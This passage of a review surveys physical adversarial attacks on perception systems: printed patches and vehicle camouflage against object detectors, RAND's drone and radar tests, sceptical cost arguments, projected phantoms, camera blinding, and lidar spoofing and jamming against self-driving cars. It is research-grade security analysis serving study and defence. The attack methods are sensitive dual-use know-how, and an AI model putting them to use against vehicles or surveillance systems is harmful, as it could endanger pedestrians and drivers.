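In Yan and colleagues' physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square in offices and corridors. The team measured success at three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side), with 20 trials for each combination. They describe the success rates as high from the front and acceptable from the sides. However, the paper's "far-range" condition is 1.5 metres, and few surveillance or vehicle cameras are that close to the people they film.

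Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed patches on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested them on a third, SSD, which they had not used to compute the patches. On a large collection of everyday photographs, SSD scored 32.08% with the patch and 52.07% with a plain white square. Any patch covers part of the object, so the white square serves as a control, and the 20-point difference is due to the computed pattern. They also ran two physical experiments. In one, they printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints, much as Kurakin and colleagues had done ten years earlier. In the other, they placed printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They report that the attack worked in both, but give example pictures rather than a count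 of trials.

These patches, like the camouflage described next, include a term for smoothness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form, where T now stands for the texture and i and j for the row and column of a pixel:

smoothness loss = Σ √[ (T(i+1, j) − T(i, j))² + (T(i, j+1) − T(i, j))² ]

Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is zero for a single flat colour and large for a texture that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. An attack optimised without a penalty on total variation tends to produce fine speckle. From a few metres away, several specks fall on one camera pixel and blend into their average colour, so the pattern disappears. The penalty favours broad blotches, which the camera can still resolve. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, the attack on Faster R-CNN weakened, with the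 detector's score rising from 29.27% to 37.81%, but the result for SSD barely changed.

Liu and colleagues covered an entire car with a computed camouflage. They optimised it in CARLA, a driving simulator, over 60 locations, four kinds of daylight, distances from 5 to 40 metres and views from all round the vehicle. They used four detectors as surrogates, chosen because their gradients differed on the same images. Dissimilar surrogates produce more general patterns, but their gradients often conflict. On a car door, one detector's gradient may favour a lighter colour and another's a darker one, and the two would cancel out in a plain average. The program therefore splits the texture into small blocks, rescales the conflicting gradients within each block so that no detector dominates, and gives more weight to whichever detector is currently hardest to fool.

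The physical test used a factory-made 1:18 scale model car, wrapped in printed film and photographed from various angles and distances. The attack counted as successful on an image if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%, so a product that kept boxes with lower confidence would still have reported some of these cars. The success rate was 65.71% against the four surrogates used to compute the pattern. Against other detectors, it was 72.76% for convolutional networks, the older design, and 70.63% for vision transformers, a newer one. The corresponding rates in the simulator were about ten points higher, at 76.81%, 82.08% and 79.99%.

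Oddly, the attack did worse on detectors the attacker could inspect than on those the attacker could not, probably because the selection favoured unusual networks that may also be harder to fool. The three figures therefore don't measure how much effectiveness an attack loses when the attacker can't inspect the detector. They do show that a printed pattern can work on a range of detectors that were not used to compute it, which neither the turtle nor the stop sign had shown. A scale model is only a partial substitute for a real car. From one metre away, a camera records it at the size of a full-sized car 18 metres away, but the model doesn't reproduce the effects of haze, dirt, sunlight on real bodywork or unevenness across several square metres of film.

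### From test objects to deployed systems

The argument for a practical threat rests on two premises. A computed pattern can survive printing and changes of viewpoint and light if the attacker averages over these variations when computing the pattern, and products that recognise objects use learned networks of the same general kind as those in the experiments. An attacker who can inspect a product's network, or find surrogates close enough to it, can therefore make a physical object that the product will misread. Athalye and colleagues claim in their introduction to have shown "conclusively" that real systems have a practical problem, but in their conclusion they write that the results "suggest" it. "Suggest" fits the evidence better, because applying results from test objects to products requires several further assumptions.

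The attacker needs a good enough copy of the model. Eykholt and colleagues justify their white-box setting by saying that someone could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a vehicle's network, and Keen Lab did hack into a Tesla. The 2026 studies relax this assumption by using public detectors as surrogates. However, their black-box targets were also public detectors, many of which share designs and training data with the surrogates. Transfer to a product can be much poorer, as Brown and colleagues found when they tried their patch on another company's phone app, although nobody had optimised that patch for printing.

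The conditions during the attack must also resemble those the attacker averaged over. An attacker who chooses the place and time has some control over this, and can improve the odds further by rehearsing. The 2016 trials with preselected pictures showed how much selection helps, and an attacker who owns the same model of car could test ten patterns in private and use the best. Average success rates understate what such an attacker can achieve, and are more informative about one who gets a single attempt at an unfamiliar system.

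The assumption with the least support is that a wrong model output leads to a wrong action. A stop-sign classifier that receives cropped signs is one component of a vehicle's system, which also has to find the sign, follow it from frame to frame and combine it with other information, which may include a map or radar data. These other steps can keep a classifier's error from affecting how the vehicle moves. Of the experiments here, only the road-sticker test followed an attack through to a vehicle's movement, and it used inside access and had no published success rate. Later tests on commercial cars, and an attack with a patterned umbrella on drones that follow people, address this assumption directly.

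## The case that the threat is smaller than laboratory results suggest

Researchers who doubt the practical threat mostly accept the experiments with the turtle, the stop sign and the road stickers, but they doubt that anyone with something to gain would use a computed pattern. They argue that attackers have simpler ways to defeat a camera, such as covering a stop sign with a bag so that a car misses it.

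### Attackers who must stay invisible

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) developed this doubt into a systematic argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The group included Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model misclassifies it. They then looked for real attackers who fit these rules, and grouped attackers by what limits their choice of input.

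| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None found |
| Keep the content of a given original | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious to people | A banned person walks past guards and a face recognition camera |
| Carry some required content | A spammer delivers an advertisement; a criminal delivers working malware |
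| Nothing in particular | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who buy a pirated broadcast of a fight put up with a cropped or re-filmed picture because they want to see the fight. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service that attackers could defeat only with invisible changes. A subtle change is easier to deny and can be used for longer before someone notices, but an attacker who can't manage one can make an obvious change or start from a different picture.

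That criticism applies to faint perturbations more than to patches and stickers, which anyone can see. The group argues that attackers have easier and more reliable options than stickers. Computing a pattern for a stop sign takes expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works against every model, from every angle and in any light. Makers of self-driving cars must already plan for signs that the wind has blown down. The group makes a similar argument about number plates. A driver gains little from a plate that software misreads, because a person can review the photograph, whereas mud or a reflective spray makes the plate unreadable to both.

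The argument that an attacker could more easily knock down a stop sign than fool the recognition system works well when the attacker only wants the sign to go unseen. It is weaker when people must not notice the attack. A fallen stop sign alerts drivers and the road crew, whereas stickers that resemble graffiti might stay up for weeks. The two attacks can also have different effects, because a car that finds no sign may behave differently from one that misreads the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

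Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no perturbation. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The ResNet-50 described earlier misclassifies 23.48% of unaltered test photographs, so an attacker with a free choice of photographs would need about four tries on average. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this attack easier. The group also tried a crude attack on what was then the leading defended classifier for handwritten digits, drawing a line across the picture at a random angle. They needed a median of six tries to cause an error, without access to the model's weights or training data.

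The paper records one disagreement between Goodfellow and his co-authors. The others thought that a model with errors across a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume matters less than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it on other models. The gradient sign formula produces a single point near each picture, and a set of such points has zero volume, yet they fool most undefended models. His objection also applies to the test set attack. An attacker who tries photographs at random will find some object that the model misreads, but hiding a particular vehicle requires the model to miss that vehicle repeatedly.

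### Evidence from phishing and spam

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, studied what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the system's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

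Neither search could easily have found a very good attack. If a computed change had made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, the page would not have been among the uncertain cases. An incident database has a similar gap, because a successful hiding attack can look like an ordinary malfunction or go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests, and write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

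*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) interprets the same data differently, citing the 9,000 pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, although these attackers draw on their knowledge of phishing instead of methods from computer vision. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an adversarial example, since many of these pages probably qualify even if nobody used a gradient to make them. The data are evidence against the use of gradients, but they give little reason to doubt the presence of determined adversaries.

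Attackers may have good reason to avoid mathematical methods. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-place method, since working hours cost more than queries, but academic papers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs. The researchers reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in money and none counted the human work.

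A product may also surround its learned model with other defences. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix learned models with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. An attack that succeeds against the deep-learning model alone would still have to get past the other layers.

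Later papers often repeat the finding without new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real gradient attacks. It adds that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and that the system isn't meant for them to query. However, an attacker can search for a weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process. This takes more trials than following a gradient, but it still optimises the attack.

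These cases all involve files and web pages, whose contents the attacker controls completely. Printing a pattern and placing it in front of a camera is harder, which strengthens the sceptics' case. But someone with a single chance to get a vehicle past a camera has more reason to compute an attack and rehearse it than a phisher, who can send out thousands of pages and rely on guesswork.

### How much the attacker has to know

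Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested the sceptical position with experiments in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for the US Department of Defense. In their scenario, American forces use AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted communications for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. They concluded that adversarial attacks of this kind pose less risk to the department's systems than academic research implies.

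Their first experiment measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, where it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly, and attacked it digitally with the fast gradient sign method. The attacker had to train a surrogate in every case except the white-box attack.

| What the attacker knows | Target's accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
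|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

This table gives little support to the sceptics' case. The attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture still achieved 85% of the white-box attacker's effect. The target's accuracy of 18% is close to useless, since random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept that a drop to this level would be enough to disrupt a military operation. When they blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy rose only to 20%.

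The experiment probably makes a black-box attack look too easy. The team suggests that the surrogate may have ended up very similar to the target because CIFAR-10 images are small and much alike. The attacker in the experiment could also change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary between systems and recommend that the department repeat the test on its production models.

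In another defence tested, the owner splits the training data among several models and keeps some of the models in reserve in case an attacker steals the one in use. With three models, each had less training data, and its accuracy under the black-box attack fell to between 10% and 12%.

Even a well-informed attacker needs a method that works outside the paper that introduced it. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz treat this as a separate part of feasibility, asking first whether an analyst can reproduce an attack from its published description or code, and then whether a malicious person could carry it out under real conditions. RAND's team reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce some, and suspected that some published results were cherry-picked.

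### A Jeep filmed by a drone

For the camera test, RAND's team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They trained three detectors, one on satellite images of many kinds of object, one on overhead pictures of cars and one on drone footage of a Humvee. The attacker had full knowledge of all three. When the team added the patches digitally to pictures from the detectors' own data sets, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

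The printed patches did much less. From about 100 feet, they could make a detector draw two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole vehicle. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" category, and the one trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep a building, but without patches all three located it in most frames. Zhang and colleagues show sample frames from the flights but do not give a success rate for each height.

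They infer that an attacker would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields to fool a distant surveillance aircraft, and so could protect only targets that rarely move. Their example puts the aircraft at 25,000 feet, about 250 kilometres from the target. But the patch size needed depends on the camera's lens as well as the distance, because the pattern has to cover enough pixels in the image. A long lens enlarges the vehicle and the patch by the same amount. The drone test shows that a detector can still find a vehicle at a resolution that blurs these patches. A pattern with broader blotches, computed for that resolution, might survive the blurring. The team made only one of its patches robust to changes in scale.

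Two further choices limit what the Jeep test can show. All three detectors used Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015. Newer detectors may respond differently, though the camouflaged scale model car showed that they aren't immune. The scenario also assumes a distant observer. A car reading a road sign, or a camera above a shop door, is usually less than 100 feet from its subject. For those systems, the low success rates other researchers later measured on commercial cars are better evidence than the Jeep test.

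### One correct frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. Suppose it hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, and the average wait for a correct detection is

1 / 0.01 = 100 frames, and 100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

The chance that the vehicle stays hidden for n frames in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 frames, 5% for ten seconds of video (300 frames) and one in 8,500 for 30 seconds (900 frames). The team expects a clever tracking program to reconstruct the vehicle's path from these occasional detections.

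In a note, they state that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame makes a failure in the next no more likely. This is rarely true of real video, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a patch that works in one will usually work in the other. Suppose the result can change only once a second, so that all 30 frames within that second agree. The attack still succeeds in 99% of frames, but the average wait for a detection is now 100 seconds. In an extreme case, the patch could fail for a single stretch of 36 seconds in an hour and hide the vehicle for the rest. The Jeep footage also suggests that errors cluster, since the effect of the patches depended heavily on the drone's height.

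The calculation also assumes that the tracking program can tell a correct detection from a false alarm. This is hard to do from one isolated box if the detector reports a non-existent vehicle somewhere in the scene every few seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so the program would also have to link boxes far apart.

Eykholt and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their stop-sign study because they expected a car to use a majority vote over several frames. A hiding attack then has to succeed in only most of the frames, rather than in every frame, as it would if the system acted on any single detection.

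A system that acts on single detections is very vulnerable to decoys. If an appearing attack succeeds in just 1% of frames, the same arithmetic gives a false vehicle every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues left decoys out of their study because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, though they note that large numbers of false detections could occupy the people who check them. Their conclusion therefore covers only hiding attacks, which may be easier to defend against than decoys. However, they point out that a decoy gives its victim examples to train on, whereas a successful hiding attack is designed to go unnoticed.

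### Cheaper ways to fool radar and voice recognition

RAND's other experiments tested simple methods alongside computed ones. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar pulses sent by a moving aircraft, so paint on a vehicle has little effect on the image. The attacker has to send energy back to the receiver. A corner reflector, made of three metal faces that meet at right angles, does this cheaply and appears as a bright spot in the image. The team added simulated one-foot-wide reflectors to radar images of military vehicles. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57% when the team scattered the reflectors at random.

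They then retrained the detector on images with reflectors over the vehicles, and its score returned to 56%. Gilmer and colleagues had argued more generally that a defender gains a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. A reflector also produces a conspicuous bright spot, which may prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look. But the defender can only retrain after discovering the attack, and in this experiment the training images had reflectors in the same position as the test images. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger reflectors could cover a vehicle completely, although such reflectors could hardly travel with it.

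The audio test is the study's most direct comparison between a computed attack and crude alternatives. A model that identifies speakers by voice was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which computes static too faint to hear, lowered this to 70%. Ordinary white noise lowered it to 56%, and reducing the recordings' sampling rate lowered it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners could not hear, significantly reduced accuracy. Turning down the volume had the weakest effect, leaving the model 75% accurate.

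The comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not programs that identify speakers. The RAND team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time against transcription when they fed the altered file straight to the model. It failed when they played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio, but even the unaltered recordings arrived with too much static to transcribe. The team also cites FAKEBOB, a newer black-box attack on speaker recognition. Its developers reported success rates of 70 to 100% over the air, though generally in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues consider audio the area where computed attacks come closest to practical use.

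RAND researchers expect a combination of sensors to stop most attacks, since a printed patch doesn't fool radar. They also warn that simply letting the sensors vote may not be enough, and cite a fatal crash in which nobody had attacked the car. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner hit a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. By RAND's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. Extra sensors make an attacker's work harder only if the software combines their readings well, and an object that confuses one sensor may confuse another.

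### When protection pays for itself

If attacks are rare, making a model robust may cost more than it saves. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) calculate this trade-off and conclude that most companies should not build robust models for now. In their calculation, A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of predictions that involve an attack. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ.

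They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its expected cost per prediction is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

The robust model makes more errors on ordinary inputs, but attacks cause no errors beyond its usual rate:

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two costs equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

z = cₐpA / (cₐp + cₙ(1 − p))

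When both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions involve attacks, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so a robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models, based on similar reasoning, in which one robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

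The result depends heavily on assuming that errors caused by an attacker cost the same as ordinary ones. If they cost ten times as much, the acceptable loss in the same example rises from 0.95 to 8.7 points, and if they cost a hundred times as much, it rises to about 48 points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one whose recipient moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

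Other assumptions in the calculation make robust models look better than they are. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If only a third of attacks on the ordinary model succeed, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls to about 0.3 points when all errors cost the same. Real robust models also fail more often under attack than on ordinary inputs. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and a company would have to spread that expense over all the predictions the model will make. Suppose the robust model gives up half a point of accuracy and every error costs one dollar. With 1% attacks, it saves 0.45 cents per prediction, so an extra million dollars spent on training pays for itself after about 222 million predictions. A large online service might make that many, but a small firm might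 never reach that number.

A company cannot use the formula to predict how often attackers will strike, because Raff and colleagues assign a likelihood to each kind of attack from their own judgement. They set it close to zero for white-box attacks on the grounds that someone with that much access has easier options. They therefore assume, rather than derive, that attacks are improbable in most business settings. They rate attacks on a model's inputs as "realistic" when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, and most outsiders who would print a patch are in that position.

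Attacks can also become more frequent quickly once someone publishes a pattern that works, and a company that blocks easier kinds of attack makes adversarial ones more attractive. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become the cheapest option eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security. They already recommend robust models for governments, banks and suppliers whose models go into other companies' products. In one of their cases, attackers could buy an antivirus program, take it apart and learn how to disguise malware as harmless software, and robust methods were one of the few workable remedies. Attackers can likewise buy a car or a consumer drone and study it in private, much as Tencent's researchers did with their Tesla.

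## The case that attackers need only leave the conditions a system was trained for

An attacker can defeat a learned system without computing a pattern, for example by knocking down a stop sign, smearing mud on a number plate or lowering the sampling rate of a recording. Sceptics cite such methods as a reason to worry less about adversarial examples, but a third group of researchers considers them the main cause for concern. These researchers argue that a system is weak wherever an input lies at or beyond the edge of its operating range, and that an attacker can find such inputs by trial and error. Soldiers who paint stripes on trucks or lay tyres on aircraft, and activists who put cones on robotaxis, use roughly this approach.

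*Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017) gives the theoretical basis for this case. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble its training data. That assumption often fails because data change over time, and an adversary can also break it on purpose. Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". Kegelmeyer traces computed image attacks to the same assumption, so crude and computed attacks have a common cause. An attacker finds the input for a computed attack by following a gradient, and for a crude one by changing the angle, light or paint and observing the result.

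Suppose a product misses a vehicle in 2% of the combinations of angle, light and covering that an attacker could arrange. An attacker who owns the same product and tests 100 combinations at random has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. As with the test set attack, that combination is useful only if the failure repeats.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

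Ordinary training does not teach a classifier to report low confidence when it receives something new. Developers compute the loss only on training pictures, so training does not directly set the scores for anything else. The list of labels usually has no entry for "none of these", so the digit network described earlier had to call random static a digit, and its training had not taught it to do so with low confidence.

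An unfamiliar input can raise a network's confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if two labels have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 73%. If an odd object activates the same internal features three times as strongly, the scores become roughly 6 and 3, because much of a network is close to linear, and the first label gets 95%. At ten times the strength, it gets 99.995%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so real inputs can't raise the scores indefinitely, but the example shows why high confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the training data contained anything similar.

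If a detector scores every box around an unfamiliar object below its confidence threshold, the software downstream receives the same output as it would for an empty road. The detector may also give the object the wrong label, as when one of RAND's detectors labelled the Jeep a building. A wrong label may not matter in a system that brakes for anything in its path, but in one that searches for vehicles, it could hide the Jeep as effectively as a missing box would.

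### Errors in the control runs

Experiments on deliberate attacks usually include runs without an attack, which show how often the system fails on its own. In the 2016 printing experiment, the classifier misread at least a fifth of the unaltered prints.

Newer models make such errors too. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) asked two vision-language models, which take pictures and text and produce text, to choose between a crowded roof and an empty one for landing a drone. On pictures set aside for testing, with no attack, GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof, but InternVL2.5, an open model, chose it 21.88% of the time.

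Distance can matter just as much. For the 2025 conference paper *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car towards a person standing beside the lane. The car carried a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In the control runs, the detector supplied by the lidar's manufacturer found the person every time between 10 and 40 metres. It found the person only 76% of the time between 60 and 70 metres and 50% of the time within 10 metres, differences that an average over all distances would hide.

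These figures support the claim that ordinary conditions can push a system to the limit of what it handles well. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could exploit this, because no one was directing the errors measured in the control runs. Those runs also didn't vary pose, weather or blur one step at a time, so they don't show where the limit lies or how sharply performance falls beyond it.

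### Images that last a fraction of a second

An attacker who wants a recognition system to fail reliably can target its sensor. The simplest method is to show the camera a picture. *bAdvertisement* (2022) defines a phantom as a two-dimensional representation of an object that deceives a driver-assistance system and triggers an unwanted reaction. An attacker can project a phantom pedestrian or road sign onto a road, a wall or a tree.

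*MobilBye* (2019) set out the reasoning behind such attacks. Earlier attacks on traffic signs had used adversarial machine learning and required a deep understanding of the target, and the paper raises the question of "whether a complicated attack is really needed". It tested a camera-based driver-assistance system from Mobileye, a large supplier of such systems, with an attack that a drone could deliver while the attacker stayed elsewhere.

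Nassi and colleagues then found in 2020 that a phantom doesn't have to last long. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a Wired article about the work, an image shown for 0.42 seconds (about 13 frames at 30 frames a second) was enough to affect a Tesla, and 0.125 seconds (about 4 frames) was enough for a Mobileye system. The effects included halting and reporting the wrong speed limit. The team also looked for the least noticeable places to insert a phantom in a video, so that an attacker might use a roadside screen without drivers noticing. Unlike stickers on a road, a projected image leaves no physical evidence.

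A phantom is a slightly awkward example for the third view, because a projected stop sign may look just like the stop signs in the training data, and a model that labels it "stop sign" has arguably described the picture correctly. But the situation, a flat image with no object behind it, lies outside the training distribution. *Ghost Attack* (2026) calls this a "depth-collapsed" flaw and argues that sharper sensors make it worse, because they reproduce the false image more faithfully. The paper applies the same idea to face recognition, using a nineteenth-century optical illusion instead of a computed pattern. The attacker needs no access to the model, the hardware or the person being impersonated.

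The early figures come from products that are now at least six years old. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports a newer test, in which a projector displayed false lane lines in front of a research vehicle for eight seconds. The paper describes such lines as exploiting the model's intended behavior of following lane markings. A test on a research vehicle can show that the method still applies to current software of this kind, but not whether Tesla or Mobileye have since fixed the weakness.

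### Saturating a camera

A camera pixel usually records brightness on a scale of 0 to 255. Suppose a pedestrian's coat reads 90 and the road behind it 120. An attacker can erase that difference just by keeping a strong light on the lens. If the light adds 200 to both, each reading stops at 255. A better classifier can't recover the difference, because the camera never recorded it.

*Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats blinding with a laser as the most basic physical attack on a vehicle's camera. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment that blinded the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle, to degrade its obstacle detection and braking, and recorded the vehicle's behaviour as data for an intrusion detector. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) concerns pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras, which merge several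 exposures to capture both bright and dark areas of a scene. Lights with an innocent purpose may also cause trouble, and *PaniCar* (2025) examines how emergency vehicles' lights affect driver assistance.

Bright light can blind a camera, but the effect on a finished car depends on things that a small research vehicle doesn't reproduce, such as how quickly the exposure adjusts, how many cameras overlap and what the software does when one of them goes white. A blinded camera is also easy to notice, since ordinary scenes rarely turn white in one frame. An attacker can reliably interrupt a camera by blinding it, but can't easily use this method to make the system report something specific.

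### False returns to a lidar

The best-measured attacks on sensors are those on lidar, which fires a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres out and back, and the lidar records a surface 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar can record a surface at 15 metres instead. Repeating this for many directions produces a cloud of false points.

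Attackers can use such pulses for an appearing attack or a hiding attack. Early injection attacks added a few hundred false points. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that a later one falsified 99% of the points across 83 degrees, or about 7,000 points. Injection requires the attacker to predict when the lidar will scan each direction. A hiding attack can avoid this requirement by flooding the receiver with so many pulses that nearly every measurement becomes random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the resulting points are close to pure noise, so software that receives only the points cannot rebuild the scene.

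Manufacturers had already added two features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and both also hinder attackers. Random timing makes the scan hard to predict. Pulse fingerprinting marks each pulse so that the receiver can reject light from another source. Sato and colleagues tested hiding attacks against both features, using a roadside device that found the lidar on an approaching car and followed it from 110 metres away. The car drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attacked runs in the table were at 60 km/h.

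| Distance from the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, attacked | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
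| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The result for the Livox lidar is very strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h before any allowance for reaction time. Against the AT128, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. The team attributes the drop to 50% at 20 to 30 metres to moments when the attacking device failed to pick up the lidar's light. But the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there.

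In two further tests, Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit the car under a hiding attack. It was travelling at only 5 km/h, to protect the equipment, and its lidar was an older model without random timing. The obstacle detector grouped neighbouring points into clusters by distance, which involves no learning from examples, so the crash was not caused by the weaknesses of neural networks. Any program would have struggled with those measurements, which makes this the clearest example of the third view.

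Other researchers have used false returns to mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching each lidar scan to earlier scans or to a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made these estimates drift in cities and indoors, where the many distinct surfaces had often protected the matching from older attacks. They also found that checking against the vehicle's motion sensors detected the attack. Attackers may not need lasers, since *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to remove objects from lidar data and to add them.

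These attacks are harder than putting out a cone. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), spoofing needs precise aim, usually tight timing and continuous contact with a moving target, and the effects of jamming end when the interference stops. The 2025 tests overcame the aiming problem with an infrared camera, a motorised mount and considerable engineering. Such an attacker doesn't have to compute a pattern but still needs expertise. Defences are also changing. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes most commercial lidars as fundamentally vulnerable and presents a chip that marks pulses by strength as well as timing. In the team's test, the chip protected 73% of the points during an attack.

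### Delays, stops and floods of alerts

An attacker sometimes needs only to delay the right answer, stop the system, or hide a correct alert among false ones.

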